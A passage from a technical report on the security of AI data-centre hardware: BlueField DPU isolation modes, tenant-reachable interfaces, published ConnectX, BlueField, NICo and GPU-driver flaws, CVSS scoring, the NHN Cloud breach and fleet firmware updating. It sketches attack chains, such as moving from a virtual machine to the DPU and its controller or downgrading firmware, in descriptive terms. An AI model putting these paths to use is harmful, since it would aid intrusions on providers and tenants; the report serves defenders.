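| Zero Trust, or restricted | Active | The Arm cores and the card's BMC | No models |

Zero Trust mode can take five abilities away from the host:

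- claiming ownership of the card's network port
- reading its hardware counters
- using the tracer, a debugging tool
- using RShim, a direct channel to the Arm side of the card
- writing new firmware to the card.

The operator can apply these restrictions individually, so an auditor should check each one as well as the mode.

Ordinary DPU mode gives little protection against a hostile tenant. By default, root on the host can switch the card to NIC mode, which takes effect after a reset. On a BlueField-3, NIC mode turns off the Arm cores and, with them, the provider's virtual switch. The operator can lock this setting, and in Zero Trust mode the host can never change it.

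The Arm operating system can turn Zero Trust mode on and off, and NVIDIA offers no way to prevent this. An attacker with root on the Arm cores could therefore restore the host's privileges. NVIDIA also documents a command that makes the same change through the card's BMC, although NVIDIA's table doesn't list that route as available by default.

### What a tenant can send to the card

Zero Trust mode can't close every interface between the host and the card, because the tenant still needs a network and storage. The last column of the table is partly an inference from the list of restrictions.

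| Interface | Who can use it | What they can send | In Zero Trust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Tenant | Packets, some of which reach software on the Arm cores | Open |
| Emulated network device | Tenant's virtual machine or host | Packets and configuration messages | Open |
| Emulated drive | Tenant's virtual machine or host | Read, write and administrative commands | Open |
| Firmware commands | Drivers on the host and in virtual machines with a virtual function | Set-up requests for the ConnectX firmware | Open, but the host has fewer privileges |
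| RShim | Root on the host; the card's BMC | Console input, network traffic and new boot images | Closed to the host |
| Management network | Administrators, the provider's control software, and any intruder on that network | Logins, settings and firmware updates | Open |

The emulated devices mostly use virtio, a standard for simple virtual hardware. A hypervisor normally simulates a virtio device in software. A BlueField can instead present itself to a virtual machine as a virtio network card (virtio-net), so the tenant can use the driver that comes with Linux. The driver puts requests in a queue in the virtual machine's memory, and the card reads them by DMA. The hypervisor doesn't examine each request, so the card has to handle malformed ones safely.

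Storage works similarly. The card presents what looks like a local drive to the tenant's operating system and fetches the data from remote servers. The tenant never needs a password for the storage network. But software on the card has to interpret the tenant's commands, and that software may have access to every volume the server uses.

RShim is the most powerful of these interfaces because it can replace the card's whole Arm operating system. If a provider leaves RShim open, a tenant with root access can install their own software on the card that is supposed to isolate the tenant.

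The management network includes a separate 1 Gb port on the card, which the tenant should not be able to reach. Whether they can depends on how the provider has wired and configured the network.

### Flaws that crossed the boundary

In September 2023 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the mode meant to contain a hostile host. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25519* (2023) reports that a "restricted host" could cause an "incorrect user management error" in the card's ConnectX firmware and gain higher privileges. The wording suggests that the firmware mistook the host for a more privileged user. The flaw affected BlueField-1 and BlueField-2 cards, among others, and has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. A year later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed it for the public vulnerability record. According to GCVE (2023), which hosts a copy, CISA knew of no exploitation but rated the technical impact as "total",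 meaning a successful attacker could fully control the vulnerable component.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) describes an authorisation error in BlueField's management interface that let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration, and gives it a severity score of 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23262* (2025) describes a flaw in ConnectX cards in similar terms but scores it only 6.3, probably because a BlueField controls more than its own traffic.

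The scoring details in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025) support that explanation. An attacker needed few privileges, and the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. The flaw mainly threatened the integrity and availability of data, and much less its secrecy. However, an attacker who can change a card's configuration might be able to weaken its isolation and then read data another way. The published description doesn't specify whether "local access" means an account on the host or on the card, so it's unclear whether a tenant could have exploited the flaw directly. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists fixes for four firmware branches.

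The most serious of these flaws, CVE-2026-65094, was in BlueField-3's virtio-net component. NVIDIA released fixes on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). As Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* explains, a low-privileged user of a virtual machine could send a malformed message that made the component write a value they chose to an address they chose. An attacker could use such a write to run their own code, much as GPUBreach used one to gain root on a host.

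The flaw has a score of 9.0. An attacker would not have needed to break out of the virtual machine first, because the message goes to the card through an interface that the provider deliberately gives to tenants. An IOMMU wouldn't block it, because the card is allowed to read the tenant's queue and the error happens afterwards on the card. Zero Trust mode probably wouldn't help either, since it leaves the emulated device open.

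NVIDIA found the flaw itself, and Cyber Security News reported no known attacks at the time of disclosure. The public description doesn't establish how much of the card an attacker would control. If the component ran with high privileges on the Arm cores, the attacker could probably change the network rules for every tenant on that server and reach the card's storage connections.

A provider that doesn't use virtio-net avoids this flaw, but virtual functions, the alternative, have had similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes a bug, also rated 9.0, that let a user with an ordinary virtual function run code on a ConnectX or BlueField card.

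### The software that manages the DPUs

A provider with thousands of DPUs configures them with software such as NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo), an open-source tool that manages bare-metal servers from installation, through each rental, to the clean-up afterwards. NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" among NICo's design principles, so NICo monitors servers only through channels outside the host's operating system. According to NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration*, NICo makes the DPU the host's primary Ethernet interface so that it can give each tenant a private virtual network.

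NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes how the controller sets network policy. Every 30 seconds, a program on each DPU requests the DPU's intended configuration from a central service, applies it and reports the result. An intruder who controlled the central service could therefore change the policy on every DPU at the site in about half a minute. Protecting the DPUs against attacks from their hosts would not prevent this, because the DPUs would accept the new policy as genuine.

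NICo also:

- installs the DPU's operating system and firmware
- manages the passwords for the servers' BMCs and start-up firmware
- supplies the images from which hosts and DPUs start
- separates tenants on the Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink networks
- cleans machines between tenants.

NICo is therefore as much a part of the isolation boundary as the DPU. An intruder who controlled NICo could also install a persistent implant on a machine and then report that the machine was clean.

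On 22 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller (NICo), rating one critical, five high and eight medium. According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), the flaws affect versions 0 to 1.9 on Linux, and version 2.0 fixes them all.

The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, has a score of 9.8, which normally means that an attacker can exploit it over the network without an account. The software contained hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys that the developers wrote into the program. Such credentials are usually the same in every installation, so anyone who learns them can use them anywhere. If the credentials were in NICo's public source code, an attacker could have read them there.

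The other flaws involved several common mistakes:

- **SQL injection** (CVE-2026-65128) lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. NICo keeps the state of every machine it manages in a database, so altering it could change who has access to what.
- **Missing authentication** (CVE-2026-65114) means that an important function didn't check who was using it. CVE-2026-65121 was a related error in how the software authenticated users.
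- **Operating-system command injection** lets an attacker run commands on the machine that runs the vulnerable service.
- **Faulty certificate checks** could let an attacker impersonate a trusted machine. NICo's services rely on certificates to identify each other.

Whether a tenant could have exploited any of these flaws depends on which services the tenant could reach. Tenants can use NICo's console service to access their machines, and NICo answers their DNS queries. A metadata service on the DPU gives their programs information about the machine. A provider can keep the central service off tenant networks, but an intruder who took over a single DPU would already have a connection to it, because the program on the card has to fetch its configuration from there.

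An attacker could start in a virtual machine, exploit the virtio-net flaw to control the DPU, and then attack NICo. Apparently no one has publicly demonstrated this whole sequence. But the two sets of flaws became public within two months of each other, and a provider that was slow to update could have had both at once.

### Isolation between services on one card

Much academic research on SmartNICs, the broader class of programmable network cards that includes DPUs, is about whether the card can isolate its own programs from one another. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) concludes that commodity cards do this poorly. They have limited controls on access to the card's memory and usually can't divide their hardware accelerators among programs safely, so one faulty or compromised program endangers all the others.

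In work cited by the survey, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated several attacks on popular SmartNICs. One let a program on the card corrupt another program's packets. Another stole the rules that a security program used to recognise suspicious traffic. A third overloaded the card's internal connections so that other programs couldn't use them.

In these attacks, the attacker already has a program on the card, which a provider normally wouldn't allow a tenant to have. But a bug such as CVE-2026-65094 could let a tenant put one there. A BlueField may not have the same weaknesses, because its Arm cores run Linux, which gives each program its own memory. That protection fails if the attacker takes over the Linux kernel or a service that runs as root.

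Zhou and colleagues proposed a hardware design, S-NIC, that gives each program its own resources on the card. It separates the programs' memory and shared parts such as caches, which might otherwise let one program learn what another is doing. According to the survey, the design needs few changes to the chip and reduces performance modestly. On such a card, an attacker who took over the virtual network device would still need another flaw to reach the storage service or the network policy.

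### Separation and concentrated privilege

The argument for DPUs is strongest when tenants have root on their servers. Without a DPU, a tenant with root can change the network card's settings without an exploit. The provider can still separate tenants at the network switch outside the server, but the switch can't control what happens inside the server or present remote storage as a local drive. With a DPU in Zero Trust mode, the tenant has to find a flaw in one of a few interfaces, which is an improvement even though researchers and NVIDIA have repeatedly found such flaws.

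A tenant can send only certain kinds of messages to a BlueField, but the code that handles them runs alongside a full operating system, a virtual switch, storage software and monitoring tools. An attacker who compromises the DPU gains more than they would from an ordinary network card because the DPU also holds the provider's policy and credentials. As with any compromised network card, the attacker might also attack the host by DMA or copy model weights as they arrive from storage.

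NVIDIA is now giving DPUs more control over the other network cards in a server. In a DGX B300, a tenant with root can normally configure the eight ConnectX-8 cards, which leaves a large gap in the control that the BlueFields give the provider. BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, closes this gap by connecting the BlueField-4 in a compute tray directly to the tray's ConnectX-9 cards. The tenant can send data through these cards but can't see or change their configuration.

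NVIDIA describes the result as "a single point of control", which is also a risk if the DPU is compromised. Astra enforces policy in the ConnectX-9 hardware, so the GPUs' traffic doesn't have to pass through the DPU's Arm cores, and an attacker who took over the DPU would not automatically see all of it. But the attacker could change the rules on every network card in the tray, which might let them redirect the traffic or connect the tray to another tenant's network.

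This is probably a good trade for a provider with untrusted tenants, as long as the provider uses Zero Trust mode, runs few services on the card and updates both the DPU and its controller quickly. The choice is less clear for an AI company that owns its servers and runs only its own jobs. A DPU could still stop an intruder with root on one host from changing the network rules, but the company would have another Linux computer to secure in every server.

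Such a company could use NIC mode to turn off a BlueField-3's Arm cores and the services on them. This removes much of the software that an attacker could target, but the company should also lock the mode and disable RShim. Otherwise, the default settings would allow an intruder with root on the host to turn the Arm cores back on, install an operating system there and remain on the card after the company reinstalled the host.

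## What vendor security bulletins show

Outsiders learn about most flaws in this firmware from the vendors' security bulletins. The bulletins list each flaw with a short description, a severity score, the fixed versions and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a worldwide public catalogue. NVIDIA publishes its bulletins on its support site and in a product-security repository on GitHub.

NVIDIA assigns the CVE numbers for its own products and writes the descriptions. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0085* (2024) includes a scorecard that grades the company's records C, or 65 out of 100, based on 326 records over 180 days. The grade presumably reflects the quality of the records, not the security of the products. Many descriptions are only two sentences long, so readers have to work out much of a flaw's importance for themselves.

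### Which boundary a flaw crosses

A flaw matters most when it gives an attacker access they didn't already have. The table sorts some published flaws by the security boundary each one lets an attacker cross.

| Boundary | What the attacker needs | Example | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant to device firmware | A virtual function | CVE-2025-23350 in ConnectX and BlueField | Running code on the card |
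| Host root to device firmware | High privileges on the host | CVE-2025-23299 in ConnectX and BlueField | Running code on the card |
| Network to device | The ability to send packets to the device | CVE-2026-24184 in Cumulus Linux | Running code on an Ethernet switch |
| GPU program to kernel driver | An ordinary account on a machine with a GPU | CVE-2025-33219 in NVIDIA's Linux driver | Higher privileges on the host |
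| Virtual machine to hypervisor | A virtual machine that shares a GPU | CVE-2025-33220 in NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager | Control of the hypervisor |

The Virtual GPU Manager is part of vGPU, NVIDIA's software for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines. According to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, CVE-2025-33220 could let a malicious virtual machine compromise its hypervisor. CVE-2024-0085, an earlier vGPU flaw, let unprivileged users perform privileged operations on the host. According to GCVE, CISA knew of no attacks using it but rated its technical impact "total".

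Flaws that an attacker can exploit just by sending packets are the most dangerous, because the attacker needs no account. The switch flaw in the table is of this kind, as was the bug in Broadcom's remote-management code that ANSSI exploited in 2010. The ConnectX flaws in the table are easier to contain, since an attacker first needs a virtual function or privileges on the host.

### Recurring bug types

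Many of the flaws occur because one component uses a value from another without checking it. One common result is an out-of-bounds write, as in CVE-2025-23350. GPUBreach exploited this type of error in the NVIDIA driver.

An integer overflow can lead to the same result. For example, a program might ask a driver for space for 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes each. The total is slightly more than a 32-bit number can hold, so it wraps around to 65,536 bytes. The driver then reserves space for one item but writes 65,537 items. CVE-2025-33219 is an integer overflow or wraparound in NVIDIA's Linux kernel module. eSecurity Planet lists four affected driver branches, R535, R570, R580 and R590, each of which needs its own fix.

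NVIDIA's September 2025 *Security Bulletin* covers six networking products and includes other types of bug. Mellanox DPDK, software that lets programs handle packets without going through the kernel, had a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Another flaw, in Cumulus Linux and NVOS, exposed sensitive information in log files. An attacker who found a password there would not need to exploit a memory error. The bulletin also covers the authorisation error in BlueField's management interface.

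A mathematical proof or a safer programming language can eliminate many out-of-bounds writes, but it might not stop a developer from logging a password or letting the wrong users run a command.

### Two ways to run code on a network card

On 1 July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351, both in the command interface of ConnectX and BlueField. A driver uses this interface to send commands to the card's firmware, such as those that set up queues or register memory. A tenant with a virtual function runs their own driver, so they can send any command.

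Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) explains that the firmware did not properly check the bounds of a command's input. A tenant could send a malformed command, corrupt the card's memory and potentially run code on the card. The attacker could also start in a container if the provider had given it a virtual function. The card's signature check would not prevent the attack, because the bug is in genuine firmware.

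Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's entry for CVE-2025-23351 reproduce the same two-sentence description from NVIDIA, and both flaws have a score of 9.0. NVIDIA may have found the same mistake in the code for two different commands, but the public records don't establish this. An administrator who wanted to block the dangerous commands until the update was ready could not tell which ones to block.

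According to Lutra Security, the affected BlueField firmware includes every version before 46.3008 on the main branch and every version before 35.8002 on LTS22, a long-term support branch. AhnLab lists 35.4554 as the LTS22 version that fixed BlueField's authorisation error in September 2025, so a card updated to that version still had the July 2026 flaw.

NVIDIA's October 2025 *Security Bulletin* covers CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in the management interface of the same two product families. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) describes it as another out-of-bounds write that lets an attacker run code, but only a privileged local user can exploit it. NVIDIA scored it 6.7.

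### How the scores work

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of answers about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. A string of abbreviations called a vector records the answers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54609* (2026) gives the full vector for CVE-2025-23351. It begins with AV:A, which means the attacker must be on an adjacent network. CVE-2025-23350 has the same vector. The table decodes this vector and compares it with a set of answers that produces the score of 6.7 for CVE-2025-23299.

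| Question | CVE-2025-23350 and CVE-2025-23351 | CVE-2025-23299 |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? (AV) | Adjacent: 0.62 | Local: 0.55 |
| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| What privileges does it need? (PR) | Low: 0.68 | High: 0.27 |
| Must another user do something? (UI) | No: 0.85 | No: 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the component's own security authority? (S) | Yes | No |
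| How badly could it affect confidentiality, integrity and availability? (C, I, A) | High: 0.56 each | High: 0.56 each |
| Score | 9.0 | 6.7 |

The calculation for the 9.0 has four steps:

1. Combine the three effects: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915.
2. Calculate the impact, using the formula for damage that can spread: 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048, with the unrounded value from step 1.
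3. Calculate how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.268.
4. Add the two results and multiply by 1.08, which gives 8.98. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 9.0.

Changing one answer at a time shows why the scores differ. Reducing the required privileges from high to low raises the 6.7 vector's score to 7.8. Then allowing the damage to spread raises it to 8.8, and moving the attacker from local to adjacent raises it to 9.0.

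That last change is debatable, because NVIDIA's description refers to a "local user" but the vector places the attacker on an adjacent network. With "local" in the vector, the score would be 8.8 instead of 9.0. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical" in CVSS, so the 0.2-point difference might greatly affect how an organisation that fixes critical flaws first treats this one.

Published ratings can also differ. Cybersecurity Help rates CVE-2025-23299 as low, while Dell's *DSA-2026-121*, a later advisory for PowerEdge servers, rates its impact as medium.

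### What the scores leave out

CVSS base scores don't account for how a particular operator uses a product. For some operators, CVE-2025-23299 is more dangerous than the ConnectX flaws that score 9.0. A company that trains models on its own bare-metal servers may not use virtual functions, in which case nobody has the access that the 9.0 flaws require. CVE-2025-23299 scores lower because it requires "high privileges", but a provider that rents out whole servers gives every tenant root, which includes those privileges.

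The score also doesn't measure how long an attacker could stay on the card. The descriptions of all three flaws mention running code on the device, but not whether that code could survive a reset or write to flash. An implant that disappears when the card restarts is much less serious than one that is still there when the next tenant arrives. The score also doesn't reflect what else the card can reach, such as a GPU's memory over PCIe.

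Other systems estimate how likely an attack is. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) gives an exploitation probability below 1% under EPSS, a statistical forecast for the following 30 days, and notes that the flaw is not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals but weak evidence about an intelligence agency, which would try to use such a flaw rarely and against few targets. Exploitation would also be hard to notice, because the attack takes place between a tenant's virtual machine and the card, where the provider's network monitoring can't detect it.

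CVSS scores each flaw separately, but attackers can combine them. An ordinary user could exploit a driver flaw to gain root on the host, then use CVE-2025-23299 to run code on the network card, which carries the server's traffic. In the table above, the driver flaw needed for this is scored 7.8 and CVE-2025-23299 is scored 6.7, so neither is rated critical.

### The GPU driver

NVIDIA's GPU driver is easier to study than its firmware. The company began distributing open-source Linux kernel modules in 2022 and has recommended them for consumer and server hardware since 2024. The security company Quarkslab found two bugs in these modules, one in the main module and one in the module that manages memory shared between the CPU and the GPU.

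Programs communicate with the modules by opening device files and sending numbered requests called ioctls. NVIDIA intends its own libraries to send these requests, but any user can send most of them directly, so an attacker can send malformed ones. Quarkslab demonstrated that an unprivileged process could use the bugs to read and write kernel memory, which usually lets an attacker become root.

This interface is especially important for containers because they share the host's kernel, and a container that uses a GPU needs access to the driver's device files. A driver bug may therefore let an attacker escape an otherwise well-configured container. A virtual machine with its own GPU is safer in this respect because it runs its own copy of the driver, so exploiting that driver gives an attacker control of only the virtual machine's kernel.

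On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA released bulletins covering 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, including some in firmware. Counting vGPU software, the total was 114. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) lists five high-severity flaws in the Linux and Windows drivers disclosed that day, most of which could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges.

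It is unclear how much of this total came from NVIDIA's own engineers, outside researchers or AI tools. Some of the flaws could be related to GPUBreach, since Lin and colleagues had found dozens of places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. The total doesn't show whether NVIDIA has fixed all of those places.

### The NHN Cloud breach

In late 2026 attackers used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver against a cloud provider. NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre has 88.5 petaflops of computing power and 107 petabytes of storage, according to the Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*. Companies, universities and research institutions use it for AI work.

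NHN Cloud disclosed the breach on 6 December. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이준영, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, summarises the company's notice. The first attempted intrusion was at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited a vulnerability in the NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container in the Gwangju data centre and installed malware. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

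According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, investigators found malicious code on some hypervisors, but NHN Cloud had not explained how the attacker got there from the container. The company had also not disclosed:

- which flaw or flaws the attacker used, or which driver versions were vulnerable
- what privileges the attacker had at the start
- how many customers' systems were affected
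- who was responsible.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that driver bugs gave the attacker access to the hypervisor, as ThreatRoundup's headline claims. The attacker may have used a second driver flaw or stolen credentials. ThreatRoundup, summarising a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, notes that NHN Cloud disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. If that tool could control hypervisors, the attacker would not have needed another driver flaw. It is also unknown whether any of the five high-severity flaws from September was involved.

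The company blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines used in the attack and reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. It published two addresses so that customers could check their records for traffic to or from either one. A match would justify an investigation, but KBY Technologies warns that finding no match doesn't prove a system is safe, because the attacker may have used other addresses.

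NHN Cloud's disclosures about the GPUs concern only the driver, which runs on the host, not the firmware on the devices. The breach is good evidence that attackers now use GPU drivers to break into AI data centres, but not that they have compromised GPU firmware. However, an intruder who controls a hypervisor normally has the privileges to send new firmware to a server's devices or to exploit a flaw like CVE-2025-23299. A provider in NHN Cloud's position should therefore check the devices as well as reinstall the hosts.

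### Why the number of flaws can mislead

More thorough searching probably explains much of why an NVIDIA bulletin lists 98 flaws, though the company's code could also be getting worse. Anyone can now read the source code of NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules, and NVIDIA's own staff found both the BlueField virtio-net flaw and the August 2026 switch flaws.

One way to test this is to find out when developers introduced each bug. If most of the bugs were old, the increase would reflect better searching, whereas many bugs in new code would be a worse sign. But bulletins seldom contain that information. The entry for CVE-2025-23350, for example, lists all BlueField versions before the fixed one as affected, which doesn't show when the bug first appeared. Its CVE number is also a poor guide, because companies often reserve numbers in blocks before they know what they will use them for. NVIDIA reserved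 this one in January 2025 and published the flaw almost 18 months later.

A low count can be equally misleading, as it is for the NVSwitch chip, which few outsiders can afford to study.

For similar reasons, the number of entries can't show whether NVIDIA's products are more secure than those of AMD, Intel or Broadcom. These companies sell different mixes of products, and each assigns its own CVE numbers, so one might give separate numbers to bugs that another would group together. It is more useful to compare the mistakes themselves, because the same kinds recur across the industry. For example, Broadcom's network card didn't check the length of a username, and the GPU firmware affected by CVE-2026-45198 didn't check a pointer from the host's memory. A buyer could compare how quickly each vendor fixes such mistakes and how much it discloses about them.

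No bulletin covers a flaw that only an attacker knows about, and vendors usually withhold details of known flaws until a fix is ready. A vendor can also fix a bug without announcing it, because its engineers didn't realise the bug affected security or because the company preferred not to publish it. An operator who installs only the updates named in bulletins would miss these fixes.

Outsiders can look for unannounced fixes by comparing two versions of the firmware. The tools that Rudloff and colleagues built for reading iRISC code should make this much easier for the ConnectX-5. After a vendor announces a fix, attackers can use the same method to locate the bug and attack cards that nobody has updated. Firmware encryption on recent NVIDIA GPUs makes the comparison harder for attackers and for customers who want to check what NVIDIA has changed.

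## Updating firmware and blocking rollback across a fleet

Firmware fixes usually go from the chip maker to the server maker and then to the operator, who has to take servers out of service to install them. Devices remain vulnerable until they are running the fixed firmware. An attacker may later be able to undo the fix by reinstalling the old firmware, which still has a valid signature.

### From chip maker to running device

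Suppose an operator has eight-GPU Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers with ConnectX-7 network cards. A fix for CVE-2025-23299, the flaw that lets a privileged user run code on the card, would reach the cards as follows.

1. NVIDIA corrects the bug and releases new firmware. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025), version 46.1006 was the first on the main branch with the fix.
2. NVIDIA issues a security bulletin, in this case on 21 October 2025. The CVE record appeared the next day.
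3. Dell offers the firmware in its own package and publishes an advisory, which it did on 3 March 2026.
4. The operator tries the package on a few servers and then drains the others in batches. Draining a server means giving it no new jobs and waiting for its current ones to finish, or moving them elsewhere.
5. An administrator or an automated tool installs the firmware through the host or the BMC.
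6. The card starts the new firmware after a reset. Some other parts, such as those in the GPU tray of a DGX H100, need a full power cycle.

Dell doesn't supply updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards and refers customers to NVIDIA. The administrator of a single server may therefore need firmware from two companies.

Draining requirements are especially strict for GPUs. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells DGX H100 administrators to stop all GPU activity, because even the command that displays a GPU's status can prevent a VBIOS update. It also tells them not to add user jobs, diagnostics or monitoring services during an update, since a heavy load can leave a component unusable. Operators may therefore see less of what a server is doing during the update.

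A large training job makes this harder, because it needs all its servers at once. To update one of them, the operator has to swap in a spare, or save the job's progress and stop the job. Suppose an operator with 1,000 eight-GPU servers updates 20 at a time and each batch takes two hours. The whole update takes 100 hours and loses 16,000 GPU-hours of work, which is a good reason not to install every release.

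NVIDIA describes two ways to update BlueField cards. In the "offline" method, the card leaves service immediately, restarts in a maintenance mode, installs the update and restarts again. The newer "deferred" method, which NVIDIA supports only at beta level, copies the update to the card while its services keep running and applies it at a later reset. Until that reset, the card runs the old firmware, so an inventory has to record both the running version and the installed one. Trying to queue a second update before activating the first fails, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue. Cancelling the waiting update requires restarting both the DPU and its BMC.

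### Tools for a whole fleet

Large operators need software to find outdated devices and schedule their updates. NVIDIA's tool for this is NICo, a controller for bare-metal servers. NICo communicates with each server's BMC through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. According to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup*, the BMC must be able to list firmware versions and install updates without the host's help.

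NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates* gives a different procedure for each kind of component:

| Component | How the update happens |
|---|---|
| Host BMC and start-up firmware | NICo detects outdated versions and updates them during service windows |
| A DPU's network firmware | NICo sets up the DPU again if the version differs from the operator's baseline |
| A DPU's BMC and security controllers | NICo checks and updates them when it sets up the DPU |
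| NVIDIA platforms such as the GB200 | Staff follow a manual procedure, after which NICo resumes its checks |
| Other server makers' packages, such as Supermicro's | Staff follow the maker's instructions; NICo can schedule the work or run a script |

The manual step for the GB200 is surprising, since these racks are among NVIDIA's most expensive products. NVIDIA does offer automation for parts of them. Its NVOS manual strongly recommends an automatic update tool for the switch trays. NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Firmware Upgrade* describes a workflow that compares each switch's running versions with the desired ones and backs up its configuration before an update. The workflow stops if the configuration has changed unexpectedly.

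These tools are also targets. An intruder who controlled NICo could change the baseline to an old, vulnerable firmware version, and NICo might then downgrade the whole fleet.

Apparently no operator has published a detailed account of updating accelerator firmware at this scale, so outsiders don't know how often updates fail or how outdated the firmware in most fleets is.

### Parallel branches and version drift

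NVIDIA maintains several lines of network card firmware at once. General releases come out every few months. Long-term support (LTS) branches receive bug fixes and security patches for up to three years, so operators can avoid larger changes. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 release history lists 50 versions, including releases from the LTS branches of 2022 through 2025.

In a version number such as 28.46.3048, 28 stands for the ConnectX-7, 46 for the release and 3048 for the build. The same release for the ConnectX-8 is 40.46.3048. Security bulletins usually leave out the first number because one fix applies to several cards.

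Some systems need their own firmware packages. NVIDIA warns that its June 2026 ConnectX-7 release is not for "GB/B customers" (presumably those with Blackwell systems such as the GB200 NVL72), who must use a designated package. Server makers add more variation. For example, the ConnectX-8 firmware that Cisco lists for its UCS C880A M8 doesn't appear in NVIDIA's table of 2025 LTS releases.

An operator might buy servers in several batches, replace failed cards with newer ones and postpone updates on busy machines. The result is version drift, in which devices that should be identical run different firmware. Updates also depend on each other. In February 2026, NVIDIA began signing its cards' expansion ROMs only with a newer Microsoft certificate. A server whose BIOS doesn't recognise that certificate can't load the ROM under Secure Boot, so the administrator has to update the BIOS first. NVIDIA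 also ended compatibility between new firmware and two older versions of its update tools in October 2025.

Even checking whether a card is up to date can be difficult. Lutra Security lists every 2024 LTS version before 43.8002 as vulnerable to CVE-2025-23350, the flaw that could let a tenant with a virtual function run code on the card. NVIDIA published version 43.8002 in September 2025, but the next update, in January 2026, had a lower number, 43.4100. A scanner that compares version numbers would therefore report the newer version as vulnerable. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2026) mentions security hardening in 43.4100, which suggests but doesn't prove that it includes the fix. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by installing 43.8016, the next update in that branch.

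The latest listed update to the 2023 LTS branch, U7, is version 39.5172, which is below the fixed version, 39.8002. NVIDIA calls 39.8002 "U4.5", although it came out after U5. If NVIDIA built it from U4, as the name suggests, it might lack fixes from U5, including the one for CVE-2025-23299. An operator who can't get NVIDIA to confirm that 39.8002 includes those fixes would do better to move to the 2025 LTS branch, whose version numbers are above the thresholds for both flaws.

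### How long fixes take

Dell's advisory for CVE-2025-23299 came 132 days after the CVE record. Dell took longer to respond to NVIDIA's bulletin of 2 September 2025, which covered a flaw in ConnectX cards. Dell published *DSA-2026-119* on 26 February 2026, 177 days after the bulletin, and added the details for the ConnectX-5 on 11 March, 190 days after the bulletin.

These figures may overstate the delay, because Dell could have offered the firmware before publishing the advisory. Both advisories link to the same ConnectX-7 package, for example. The figures also cover only one server maker. Still, an operator who waits for the server maker's advisory before acting could remain exposed for four to six months after a flaw becomes public.

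Following an advisory exactly can also leave some cards vulnerable to other flaws. The table compares the versions in Dell's 3 March advisory with the fixes for CVE-2025-23350. NVIDIA had already released those fixes but had not yet disclosed the flaw.

| Card | Version in Dell's advisory | Fix for CVE-2025-23350 on that branch | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-5 | 35.4554 | 35.8002 | No |
| ConnectX-6 VPI | 43.3608 | 43.8002 | No |
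| ConnectX-6 Lx and Dx | 46.3048 | 46.3008 | Yes |
| ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 | 46.3048 | 46.3008 | Yes |

ConnectX-5 owners who also followed Dell's other advisory got version 35.8002, which included the fix, though neither advisory mentioned it. The other advisory doesn't list the ConnectX-6 VPI.

### Fixes released before disclosure

NVIDIA released the fix for CVE-2025-23350 more than nine months before it disclosed the flaw. Its *ConnectX Family Firmware Release Notes* (2025) date the fixed ConnectX-5 version to 18 September 2025, while the CVE record is dated 1 July 2026. The notes for the fixed ConnectX-7 release, 28.46.3048, carry almost the same date. They describe "security hardening enhancements" without naming a flaw, and NVIDIA (2025) recommends that customers upgrade.

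Other fixes followed the same pattern:

| Flaw | A fixed release | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299 (ConnectX and BlueField) | 39.5050, June 2025 | 22 October 2025 | About 4 months |
| CVE-2025-23350 (ConnectX and BlueField) | 35.8002 for the ConnectX-5, 18 September 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 286 days |
| CVE-2026-24185 (NVOS on InfiniBand switches) | 25.02.6077, October 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 10 months |

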